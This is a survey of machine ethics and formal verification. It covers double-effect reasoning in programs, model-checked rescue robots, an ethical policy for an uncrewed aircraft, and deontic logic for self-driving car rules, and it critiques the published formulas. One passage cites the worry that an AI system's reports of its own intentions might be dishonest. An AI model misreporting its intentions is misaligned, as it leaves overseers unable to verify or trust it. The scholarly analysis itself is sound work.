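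Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 to look at how an agent involves the victim. In harmful direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something to further a purpose, and they are harmed at least partly because of that involvement, whether or not the harm itself is useful. The man on the footbridge is a victim of direct agency because the plan uses his body. The man on the side track is not, because the plan would work just as well without him. The terror bomber also uses the civilians, whether they have to be dead or only have to look dead.

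Quinn's category includes some acts that people admire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others deliberately involves himself in what kills him, so his death no longer counts as a side effect that is permissible under the doctrine. Quinn held that direct agency needs a larger offsetting benefit, not that it is always wrong. A programmer would still have to decide how much larger.

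The program would also need to represent people. Lindner and colleagues list the absence of explicit agents as a limitation of their models, but Juno's Kantian reasoner records whom each consequence affects. If the designer recorded that the body on the track affects the man, the reasoner would forbid the push even if that consequence counted as neutral, because he gains nothing from the rescue. It would still allow the lights.

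Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, rejects any metaphysics of closeness and relies on the ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. Most people would say that blowing a man to pieces is killing him, so the explorers' excuse fails. But no one has written this understanding down as a rule, so a programmer would have to make the judgement case by case.

Foot herself gave up double effect in favour of a distinction between negative duties, such as not injuring people, and positive duties to help them. The driver of a runaway tram must injure either five people or one, so he should injure one. A judge who frames an innocent man to stop a riot injures him to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker. Foot's distinction forbids the push whether or not the man's death is a means, and it does not forbid the lamp, which injures nobody. However, it gives less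 support to pulling the switch in HERA's bystander case, because the bystander is not driving the trolley and would injure one person to aid five.

No answer is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds no clear resolution, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the objection is an unsolved dilemma.

Repairs made by moving a number are also hard to trust because the designer's moral judgments can influence them. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A designer who already thinks that the lamp is harmless and the push is wrong may therefore find it natural to put the electricity off the causal path and the man's injury on it. The program then returns the designer's own verdicts, so its agreement with them is little evidence that the rule is right.

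### Two definitions of means and intention

HERA builds on a formalization that Bentzen published in 2016 and applied to a robot dilemma studied by Alan Winfield and colleagues. It represents actions, causes, intentions and utilities, and determines whether an action is permitted by checking whether a formula is true. HERA uses the but-for test to identify means and takes the intentions behind each action from the designer's list, which can include only things that the action causally influences.

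Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) define both notions differently in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. To decide whether a harm is a means, they remove the people and objects involved in it. If the good effect still comes about, the harm was a side effect. To test the death of the man on the footbridge, the program deletes every formula that names him. There is then nobody to stop the trolley, and it kills the people ahead, so his death counts as a means even though only his body was needed. If the program does the same for a man on the side track, the switch still works and the people on the main track survive, so his death counts as a side effect.

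They ran both cases with two people to save. The models had 39 formulas for the switch and 38 for the push. The two cases differed only in the test for means, which the switch passed and the push failed. The result is the same whether or not the designer separates the man's death from his body being on the track, so it avoids the form of the closeness problem that defeats the but-for test.

The printed formula does not match this description. Γ is the set of formulas describing the situation, and ⊗ is the subset that does *not* mention the people and objects in question. The definition takes Γ − ⊗ as its premises, which are the formulas that do mention them. To match the description, the premises should be ⊗. The definition also uses a material conditional, so if either effect does not occur, the first counts vacuously as a means to the second. This causes no problem in the paper's version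 of condition 4, which covers only effects that occur.

Removing people and objects can also count too many harms as means. Suppose a robot sends a firefighter to rescue a child, and the firefighter burns her hand. Without the firefighter there is no rescue, so the burn counts as a means, though it helped nobody. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and acknowledge that it becomes less intuitive when two events share an object. The smart home has this problem if the harm is that the lamp uses power. Deleting every formula about the lamp leaves the residents in the dark, so the evacuation is forbidden again despite Dennis and Fisher's repair. If the harm is a higher bill for an owner who lives elsewhere, deleting the owner leaves the lamp working, and the evacuation is permitted.

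They also sketch a test for planning programs, which counts a harm as a means if it is a precondition of a step earlier in the plan than the one that produces the good effect. No step requires the man on the footbridge to be dead, so this test would permit the push. According to *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), the logic programs of Berreby and colleagues forbid an action if it causes a bad effect that leads to a good one. What this rule forbids also depends on where the designer puts the bad effect in the causal chain.

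Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive intention from duty. In their simulations, the agent ought to save the two people, knows its situation and believes that it has this obligation. From these premises, the program derives that the agent intends to save them. A smart home with a duty to keep its residents safe would then have the good intention that Dennis and Fisher's printed model lacks. The designers still had to write the obligation in by hand.

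They argue that a program cannot always infer intentions from utilities, since most people would value a million dollars without intending to win it. They also imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, so only the other complies with double effect. Checking compliance therefore requires access to a system's intentions. They conclude that nobody could verify a complete black box this way, because its reports of its intentions might be dishonest.

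### Formalizations from 2025 and 2026

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) develops a logic in which an agent can intend one thing without intending another that it knows to be equivalent. This corrects older logics that counted too many side effects as intended. But it makes closeness harder to handle in double effect, because the more finely a logic separates intentions, the easier it is to say that someone intended the body to be on the track but did not intend the death.

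*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) rules out a murder without testing whether it is a means. Karli plans to murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. The program assumes that everyone in such a position does the same. Someone else who wants the job then murders Karli, so murder no longer gets Karli the job. The result depends on describing the plan as murder and supplying facts about what murder achieves. Someone who described the push as putting a heavy object on a track would need different facts and could get a different answer.

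*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) states the doctrine in plain words, in a constitution for an AI agent that follows moral duties. One article forbids intending harm as a means or an end, but potentially permits harm that is foreseen as a side effect. The agent has to judge for itself whether pushing a man in front of a trolley uses harm as a means, so nobody has to decide which variable carries the −1. This is close to Chappell's reliance on ordinary understanding, but it provides no formula for a theorem prover or model checker to examine.

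## A rescue robot and an aircraft: what model checking proved

Under the doctrine of double effect, whether an action is permissible depends partly on how its harm comes about. A simpler kind of rule ranks the possible outcomes and picks the least bad one, regardless of whether a harm is a means to an end. Researchers have model checked three programs that use this kind of rule, two for robots and one for an uncrewed aircraft. They proved most of the properties they checked, and much of what remains unresolved involves options that the rule ranks equally.

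### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that should stop people from falling into a hole. A program that they call a consequence engine simulates every action the robot could take next, along with what the people nearby will probably do, and scores the danger to everyone involved. In their example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. A person is walking towards the hole, and the robot has four possible actions:

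| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot does whatever is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger to the person. Here the danger to the person differs between actions, so the robot chooses "ahead right". It bumps into her, at some risk to both of them, and keeps her out of the hole. Winfield and colleagues note that this closely matches Asimov's first law, including its clause about inaction, but they do not suggest that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

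The test used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A ran the engine, and robot H stood in for the person. H drove straight ahead and could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in A's software. But H swerved to avoid obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way. Twice a second, the engine predicted the next ten seconds and compared about thirty places A could move to. A saved H in every run.

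The team then added a second stand-in, H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as H. A saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Winfield's (2014) blog post *On internal models, part 2* reports that A saved one robot in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. There was clearly time to save one, so the team studied the videos of the failures. A would start towards one robot, turn almost immediately towards the other, and lose so much time that it reached neither, which Winfield calls dithering.

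The rule allows this. If A saves H, the scores are 4 for H and 10 for H2, and if A saves H2, the scores are reversed. Neither outcome is less unsafe than the other, so the rule permits either rescue. The engine also starts afresh every half second and gives no extra weight to a rescue already under way. A succeeded when small differences in starting position and timing broke the tie, because the engine then detected one danger before the other. Each of A's choices in the 14 failed runs was consistent with the stated rule, so checking one decision at a time would have found nothing wrong.

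Winfield and his team decided against programming a rule for the dilemma, partly because they thought ethicists should choose it and partly because they wanted to test a balanced case. But a rule that the robot must finish any rescue it starts wouldn't favour either person, and it would probably have saved somebody in most of those 14 runs. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had thought of this. In his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot faced with two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice.

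### The engine on a five-by-five grid

Experiments could not establish that the engine always takes the most ethical option, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used model checking in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). Their checker, AJPF, is part of the same MCAPL framework as the smart home's reasoner. It requires a Java program with a finite number of states, so they rewrote the engine and replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two people, H1 and H2, start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, while each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

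The team verified that the robot always reaches its destination. They could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because in this model people do fall. The robot moves in straight lines, and sometimes the hole lies between it and a person who is about to fall. The team therefore proved a weaker property, which Dennis (2023) states in words in the slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*. If the robot has a safe route to a person whenever it believes that person is in danger, the person never falls in. They proved this for H1 and then for H2.

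Both proofs succeeded, which was surprising because if H1 and H2 step towards the hole at the same moment, the robot should have to choose between them, and the property should fail for the one it abandons. They succeeded because of the robot's first move. The robot can't tell that anybody is in danger until the people have moved at least once, so it starts by heading for its own goal. It always goes to the far corner, the closest point to the goal that it can safely reach. From there, whenever both people are in danger at once, the hole leaves the robot no safe path to H2, so the property requires nothing of it in H2's case.

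The team also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. H1 never falls into the hole, and H2 falls in with a probability of 0.71875. The same theorem is true of both. It holds for H2 despite these falls because its condition fails in the runs where H2 needs help and doesn't get it. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among the safe squares equally distant from the hole.

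The printed formula has a further problem. With G for "always", it reads:

G(B(danger to H1) ∧ B(path to H1)) → G¬B(H1 in hole)

Read literally, the first G covers only the condition, so the formula applies only to runs in which the robot believes at every moment that H1 is in danger. No such runs exist, because the robot does not believe this at the start, so the formula would be vacuously true even of a robot that never moved. The paper is probably just using brackets loosely. Another of its formulas has the same layout, and the text beside it reads "it is always the case that if", which would put the whole conditional inside the G.

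The grid gives very different results from the laboratory:

| Result | Physical robots (33 runs) | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody falls in | 9% | 28% |
| One falls in | 48% | 72% |
| Both fall in | 42% | 0% |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot can reach any square in a single step. The people in the model also move at random, whereas the physical stand-ins drove steadily towards the hole. Because a rescue takes only one step, the robot has no time to hesitate and turn back halfway. The failure that Winfield saw in 14 of 33 runs therefore cannot occur in the model, and no property checked on that model could have revealed it.

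The checked engine also reaches its decisions differently from the physical robot. The robot added up weighted scores for its distance from the goal, its own danger, the danger to the others and its distance from them, and took the action with the highest total. As Dennis and Fisher explained in 2018, the verification converted these numbers into logical reasoning about how severe an outcome is and who suffers it. The checked engine first keeps only the actions with the least danger to humans, then, among those, the ones with the least danger to the robot. It uses distance from the goal only to choose among the actions that remain. Progress towards the goal can therefore never outweigh danger to a person, as it could in a weighted sum. The robot's builders had chosen weights that produced the same priorities, but the verification did not cover those weights.

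In a second check, the team tested the engine alone, without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. They proved that if the selected action lets a human fall into the hole, every other action does too. They also proved that if the selected action sends the robot into the hole, every other action either does the same or leads to a human falling in or being in a collision.

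These results don't depend on an arena's layout, so they are better evidence about the engine's priorities than anything proved on the grid. But they take the predictions as given, and each action involves at most one human collision. When several people are involved, the engine adds up their danger scores in order to harm as few of them as possible. With the numbers from 2014, three collisions score 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole to avoid bumping into three others. To reveal this, a check would need to allow two or more collisions per action and include a property comparing them with a fall.

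### A governor that follows Asimov's laws

The grid experiment had shown that it is hard to extract an accurate model from ethical code embedded in a larger robot program. For *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote the ethical code as a separate module, which software translates automatically for the model checker. The module is a governor for humanoid NAO robots that ranks tasks by Asimov's three laws. The team chose these laws because they are familiar and simple, and did not recommend them as a real code of ethics.

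For each task, a simulation predicts how far from danger the human will end up, how close the robot will get to where the human has ordered it to go, and how far from danger the robot itself will be. The governor compares two tasks on the first measure, and uses the second and then the third only to break ties. If all three are equal and the human is close to danger, it chooses the task with the shorter walk, since a walking robot may fall over. If the human is far from danger, it chooses the task that has the robot arrive early and wait, which leaves a margin for errors in the simulation.

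Two tasks count as equal on a measure if both meet its threshold, so the tie-breaker can have more influence than its low rank suggests. In one demonstration, a second NAO playing the human walked towards a dangerous object, and the governor compared several points where the robot could block its path. With the tie-breakers switched off, the robot chose the point that kept it further from the danger. In the next demonstration, the team switched them on and lowered the danger threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. Two points now counted as safe for both human and robot, and the robot chose the later one because it allowed a longer wait. As a result, it stopped the human much closer to the dangerous object than before, which few people would expect from the lowest priority on the list. The new position did have an advantage, since the robot stood directly in the human's path instead of approaching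 from the side.

To verify the governor, Bremner and colleagues replaced the simulation with every possible combination of rankings. For a pair of tasks, each of the three measures has three possible results (the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal), and the tie-breaker has two. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, or 108 if we also count whether the human is close to danger. Three tasks form three pairs, so there are 54³ × 2 = 314,928 combinations. The checker verified each of three properties, one per law, in under a minute for two tasks, but it had not finished for three tasks when the team stopped it after a week.

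Many of the combinations were impossible in practice. For example, task 1 might be better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. The governor then selects nothing, because no task is best. The checker quickly found such a case when the team tried to prove that the governor eventually selects one of the three tasks. This extra property was important because the other three properties all begin with "if the governor selects task 1", so a governor that never selects anything satisfies them vacuously.

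The team then added the assumption that the rankings were transitive, meaning that if one task beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. With this assumption, all the properties held, though each took about three days to check. The models for the three laws had 1.7 million states. Transitivity is a reasonable assumption for distances and times, and the team supplied informal proofs of it. They also assumed that no two tasks ever have the same value on any measure. Otherwise, two tasks could tie even on the tie-breaker, and the governor would again select nothing.

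Bremner and colleagues considered three tasks sufficient because the robot's planner adds three blocking points when the human is in danger. But in their rescue demonstrations, the governor compared five tasks: those three points and two objects the robot could walk to. Five tasks form ten pairs and, counted the same way, about 4 × 10¹⁷ combinations. The result very probably holds for five tasks, since the best of five transitively ranked tasks is the one that beats each of the others, but this argument was made by hand and the checker did not confirm it.

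Two of the three printed formulas do not match their descriptions. The third-law property is described as requiring that if the governor selects task 1 although task 2 is safer for the robot, then task 1 must be better at protecting the human or obeying the order. The formula swaps the human and the robot, so it applies only when the governor selects task 1 although task 2 is safer for the human. A correct governor never does this, so the formula is vacuously true and does not limit how much danger the robot accepts. The first-law formula swaps the two tasks, so it forbids the governor from selecting the task that is safer for the human.

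These are probably misprints, since the team reported that all three properties held. A model checker given the formulas as printed would immediately reject the first-law formula, with a counterexample showing the mistake, but it would pass the third-law formula.

### The aircraft's ethical policy

Ethan, the program for the uncrewed aircraft, is older than this governor. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, introduced it and described how an aircraft might choose between bad options in an emergency. In normal flight, Ethan follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations pilots must obey, and treats these plans as ethical. If no plan is available or the current one isn't working, it requests new plans from a route planner, which labels each one with the ethical principles it might violate.

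Ethan then consults its ethical policy. As Dennis and Fisher define it, a policy is a finite set of principles together with an order that compares any two of them by how unethical it is to violate them. Two principles may rank equally. The aircraft's policy has four, from the most serious to the least:

- f₁: do not harm people
- f₂: do not harm animals
- f₃: do not damage the aircraft itself
- f₄: do not damage property

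The policy ranks principles, so Ethan also needs a way to rank plans, which may violate several principles at once. In Dennis's slides from 2023, one plan is worse than another in any of these cases:

- It violates a principle and the other plan violates none.
- Leaving aside the principles that both plans violate, its worst violation is more serious than the other plan's worst.
- Their worst violations are equally serious, but it violates more principles.

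In the 2013 paper, two plans are equally ethical if neither is worse than the other. The comparison considers only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly, so landing on one person and landing on a crowd would rank equally.

In one of the paper's scenarios, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off while a crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. The designers use more specific concerns here, numbered from least to most serious: damaging the aircraft itself (1), hitting airport hardware (2), hitting people (3) and hitting a crewed aircraft (4). Turning left violates 1 and 2 because of the runway lights. Turning right violates 1 and 3 because a member of staff is standing there. Continuing straight violates only 4. Ethan turns left because the worst violation on that route is a 2.

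The program listing for this scenario has the numbers the other way round, with 4 for damage to its own aircraft and 1 for hitting the crewed one. Under the paper's definition, where a higher number is worse, an aircraft with that policy would drive at the crewed aircraft. The reversal may be a slip in an abridged listing, since the listing for the next scenario uses the numbers correctly. But a proof that the program always picks the least unethical plan according to its policy would also hold for the reversed policy. Anyone who ran this scenario and saw where the aircraft went would notice the mistake.

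### What the aircraft proofs covered

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner gives a wrong label, the agent can therefore make a bad choice without contradicting the proof.

According to Dennis's slides, the team varied the aircraft's inputs in three ways. The first set of checks used plans with no content and tried every combination of violated concerns. The second fixed the plans and their consequences and varied which plans were available. The third varied whether each plan succeeded.

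The 2013 paper gives an example of the third kind. Another aircraft approaches head-on, and Ethan turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

| Plan | Concerns violated (seriousness) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

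Ethan first tries turning left, then returning to base, and makes an emergency landing only if both fail. The team proved one property for each of the four concerns, and each proof took 21 to 25 seconds. Each property is that if the chosen plan violates the concern, every plan not yet tried violates either that concern or one listed after it, which is at least as serious.

These four properties are weaker than the claim that Ethan always chooses the most ethical plan. Suppose turning left has failed and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing before trying to return to base. The landing violates three concerns. Returning to base violates one of them, the most serious, which is a collision with an aircraft. That one violation is enough for the faulty agent to satisfy all four properties, although returning to base is plainly better under the policy. Dennis and colleagues mention that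 further, similar properties can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice. In this scenario, such a property would have to account for violations other than the worst one.

### Choosing where to land

The emergency landing that Dennis and Fisher describe in 2024 belongs to the second kind of check, in which the available plans vary. They present it as validation, a test of whether the designers chose the right rules. The aircraft has up to four places to land. An earlier version of the scenario, in the 2013 paper, had three of them and gave the planner's labels in more detail:

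| Site | Principle violated (2024) | Concerns violated (2013), with seriousness |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | none | not among the options |
| Empty public road | f₄ | critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) |
| Field with power lines | f₄ | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | f₁ | people (5), 500-foot rule (2) |

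With the 2024 labels, the empty field is the best site because it violates no principle, and the field with people is the worst because it violates f₁, the most serious one. The road and the power-line field each violate only f₄, so they are equally ethical under the rule for comparing plans. The policy therefore allows the aircraft to land among power lines when it could have used an empty road.

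The more detailed labels from 2013 lead to a different choice. Both sites threaten critical infrastructure and break the 500-foot rule, but the power-line field also endangers objects on the ground and the aircraft. With the shared violations set aside, the field still has violations 3 and 1 and the road has none, so Ethan chooses the road. The 2024 summary groups infrastructure and objects on the ground as "property" and omits the risk to the aircraft. If the planner labelled the power-line field with f₃ as well as f₄, Ethan would again choose the road under the same policy.

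There are 15 possible combinations of available sites, not counting the one with nowhere to land. The tie affects two of them. In both, the road and the power-line field are available and the empty field isn't, and they differ only in whether the field with people is available. The policy doesn't settle these cases, and the 2013 paper has no rule for choosing between equally ethical plans. Many logic programming languages take the first applicable rule on a list, as Bremner and colleagues note of their own system. If Ethan treats tied plans the same way, the landing site depends on the order in which the planner lists them.

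A proof that the aircraft picks a most ethical plan holds whichever of the two sites it chooses. The test that Dennis and Fisher describe doesn't determine which one it chooses either. They checked that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable, "and so on", and the tie doesn't affect that condition. In the slides, Dennis instead has the aircraft land on a road only if no field is available. Taken literally, this would send the aircraft into the field with people before it tried the road, which nobody intended.

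The checker would detect the tie only if a designer added a separate property stating that the aircraft never lands among power lines while the road is available. With the 2024 labels, that property would fail if the planner listed the power-line field first and Ethan took the first of two equal plans. If the planner always listed the road first, the property would pass, and the tie would remain in the policy undetected until someone changed the order of the list.

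## Right of way and blame in rules for self-driving cars

A self-driving car shares the road with drivers who make their own choices, so its rules must specify what it owes them and what it can expect from them. In 2017 Mobileye, a company that makes self-driving technology, proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, translated several of them into deontic logic and derived two consequences that they considered unacceptable. The first comes from the translation, while the second points to a real gap in RSS, although their formula doesn't quite capture it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, revised the translation and tested a model checker for duties.

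### Mobileye's five rules

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics. They did not promise that a car would never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it. They wanted a car that never causes one. RSS starts from five rules, roughly as follows:

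1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The paper then defines these rules in terms of distances, speeds and braking. For the first rule, the rear car must keep at least this distance (or zero, if the result is negative):

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

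Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the distance is 6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25, or about 34 metres. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the last term would disappear and the distance would be 59 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values, since the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

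When two cars get too close, RSS requires each to make a "proper response". For the rear car, this means braking at b or harder once its response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if all cars on a multi-lane road always respond properly, none collide.

The proof handles the cars two at a time. Each car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for every neighbour and obeys the strictest. The paper calls this a star-shape calculation. It works only because the duties never conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time.

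### Obligation as what every optimal action guarantees

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a deontic logic that the philosopher John Horty developed. Unlike the standard system, it represents who acts and what they are able to bring about. It builds up the idea of a duty in steps:

- Time is a tree of moments that branches wherever events could go differently. A history is one complete branch into the future.
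- An action rules out some histories and leaves others open. The logic treats the action as the set of histories it leaves open.
- A car sees to it that A if A holds in every history its action leaves open. It does so deliberately if A would have failed in some other history that was available to it.
- Every history has a value. One action dominates another if it turns out better whatever the other drivers do. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it.
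- A car ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. As in standard deontic logic, permission is the absence of a contrary duty.

Suppose a car is behind a slower one on a two-lane road. If an oncoming car appears, staying in lane is worth 6 and overtaking is worth 0. If none appears, staying is worth 7 and overtaking is worth 5. Staying is better in both cases, so it is the only optimal action and the car ought to stay in its lane. If overtaking with no oncoming car were worth 8, neither action would dominate the other, so both would be optimal and the car would no longer be obliged to stay in its lane.

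The definition also creates unintended duties. If every history in which the car stays in lane happens to involve low energy use, the car ought to see to it that its energy use is low. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this in their 2020 paper, reasoning that low energy use is then necessary for the best outcome.

Below, O(A) means that the car ought to see to it that A, and S(A) means that it deliberately sees to it that A.

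### A car that cannot stop

The third rule forbids taking the right of way. Let p mean that the car drives through the junction and y that every other car gives way to it. Taking the right of way is then p ∧ ¬y, and the rule translates directly to O(¬(p ∧ ¬y)). This is equivalent to O(¬p ∨ y), which means the car ought to see to it that either it stays out of the junction or every other car gives way.

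Now suppose that the car is skidding on a wet road and will enter the junction whatever it does. The proof takes three steps:

1. By the rule, every history in every optimal action is one where the car stays out or the others give way.
2. The car stays out in none of its available histories.
3. So the others give way in every history of every optimal action, which is the definition of O(y).

The skidding car therefore ought to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this unreasonable, since it has no control over the other drivers. They replaced the rule with one that they describe as more passive:

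O(G(¬g → ¬p))

G means "always" and g means that the car has been granted the right of way. In words, the car ought to see to it that it stays out whenever it has not been granted the right of way.

This reads better but has the same consequence. As a material conditional, ¬g → ¬p is equivalent to ¬p ∨ g, and "always" includes the present moment. The same three steps, with g in place of y, therefore imply that the skidding car ought to see to it that it has been granted the right of way.

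However, neither version imposes this duty in a realistic skid. In this logic, a car can have a duty to do only what it can guarantee. If the other drivers are free to keep going, O(y) is false. By the same proof, the original rule must also be false at that moment, so the duty lapses. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas welcome this behaviour in their translation of the first rule, where the duty not to hit the car ahead ends once a collision is inevitable. The absurd duty arises only if a designer insists that the rule always holds, for example by giving it to a theorem prover as a premise.

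A different formula from the same paper would work better. For rear-end collisions, the paper also considers a duty to refrain, O(¬S(collision)), under which a car must not deliberately ensure a collision. Applied to right of way, this becomes O(¬S(p ∧ ¬y)). A skidding car meets this duty unless it also ensures that somebody fails to give way. However, a car that could have stopped also meets it if it drives into the junction and relies on the others to brake. Because they might brake, it has not ensured that it takes the right of way. For the same reason, a tailgater complies with the rear-end version as long as the car ahead might not brake.

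The RSS paper avoids the problem because its definitions limit only a car's own movements. A car on the minor road must brake if it cannot enter safely. The slogan "given, not taken" is mainly a warning to the car that has priority. If another car is stuck in the junction, a driver with a green light must still brake for it if there is enough room. The slogan makes both duties sound like a ban on taking something from others, and a literal translation makes the duty depend on how those others behave.

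The ban is also satisfied if every car at a junction waits forever, just as keeping both robots out satisfies the corridor property in the model checking example. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did close this loophole, by adding a duty on the whole group of cars to grant some car the right of way.

### Accidents between other cars

The second result concerns the star-shape calculation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take it to mean that an RSS car is responsible only for accidents between itself and others, not for what happens between two other cars. They object that a driver who keeps braking for no reason can cause a pile-up further back.

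Let φ be an accident between two other cars. S(φ) means that the self-driving car deliberately brings φ about, and S(¬S(φ)) means that it refrains from doing so. They read RSS as allowing the car to refrain from refraining, S(¬S(¬S(φ))). By a theorem of this logic, that is equivalent to S(φ), deliberately bringing the accident about.

Each of the car's possible actions either guarantees the accident or doesn't. The car refrains if it chooses an action that doesn't guarantee the accident, and refrains from refraining if it chooses one that does. If no action guarantees the accident, both formulas are false. So if RSS allows a car to refrain from refraining, it allows the car to bring about accidents between others.

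The theorem is correct but contributes little to the conclusion. If the car has no duty to avoid S(φ), then S(φ) is permitted by definition, and the step about refraining is unnecessary. The conclusion depends on whether RSS implies that there is no such duty or merely does not include one.

The two remarks that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite don't settle this in their favour. Both are about how to calculate a car's response to several neighbours without contradictions, not about whom to blame for an accident between two of them. Elsewhere the RSS paper states the aim that a car should never be part of the cause of an accident. The lack of a rule against something also doesn't necessarily make it permissible, since RSS has no rule about playing loud music at night either. In Horty's logic, duties depend on the values of histories, so if a designer gives a low enough value to accidents between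 others, the car will have a duty not to bring them about, even if the five rules don't cover them.

The formula also fails to cover the authors' own example. Suppose a red, a blue and a green car are driving in a line at 20 metres per second. The red car brakes hard for no reason. The blue car has kept its distance and brakes at 4 m/s². The green car is only 10 metres behind the blue one, takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard. It needs 20 metres more than the blue car to stop, so the two collide. But the green car could have kept a longer gap or braked harder, so the red car's braking did not guarantee the accident, and S(φ) is false. The formula requires a driver to make an accident inevitable, which is stricter than the everyday complaint that a driver made one more likely.

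The complaint is justified. RSS limits how hard a car in front may brake but doesn't require a reason for braking, so only the green car is at fault under RSS. If all three cars had followed RSS, there would have been no accident, but self-driving cars share the road with people who tailgate. The gap matters more when RSS is used to decide liability. Hasuo infers that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the five principles, which would excuse any behavior the principles leave out.

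The red car broke the fifth rule as worded, because it could have avoided an accident without causing another by not braking. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left this rule out because they considered it too vague to formalize, but the RSS paper does define it, more narrowly than the wording suggests. The definition applies when a car is dangerously close to another that has not responded properly. The car must then avoid the collision if it can do so while keeping to its duties towards everyone else. The red car was never in such a situation, so the definition does not apply to it. Reading the rule in its ordinary sense answers the objection, but the proofs use the definition.

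Extending the definition would be difficult. A but-for test, like the one in the smart home, would count the red car's braking as a cause of the crash, but it would also count braking for a child in the road. A duty towards the cars behind would bring back the conflict between braking and accelerating, so the simple pairwise proof would no longer work. A narrower rule against hard braking without a reason would avoid both problems, but someone would have to list the acceptable reasons.

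### Duties that lapse when ignored

A car's duties change as it moves through the tree, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested some natural assumptions about how they change. One is that if an agent ought to do something eventually, has not yet ensured it and still can, then at the next moment it still ought to do it. They refuted this with a countermodel.

A driverless tractor with a queue of cars behind it illustrates the countermodel. Pulling into a lay-by to let them pass is worth 10. If the tractor drives past the lay-by, it can stop on a narrow verge to let them pass, which is worth 2, or carry on without letting anyone pass, which is worth 5. At first, the tractor ought to let the queue pass eventually, because its only optimal action, pulling into the lay-by, guarantees it. Once it has missed the lay-by, it no longer has that duty, because carrying on is now optimal, even though it could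 still let the queue pass by stopping on the verge.

That may be the right advice if the verge is dangerous. But it also lets an agent escape a duty by ignoring it until fulfilling it becomes burdensome. Duties that take effect only after another duty is breached need to be handled separately.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas made several principles of this kind valid by assuming that the agent acts optimally. For example, if someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and optimally does not go today, they ought to go tomorrow. This is valid only in a thin sense, because an optimal action guarantees whatever the agent ought to see to. Every history that remains open therefore already includes tomorrow's visit, and the agent can no longer fail to make it. Another version drops the assumption, but it holds only in models where the designer has already stipulated that the duty carries over.

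### A model checker for duties

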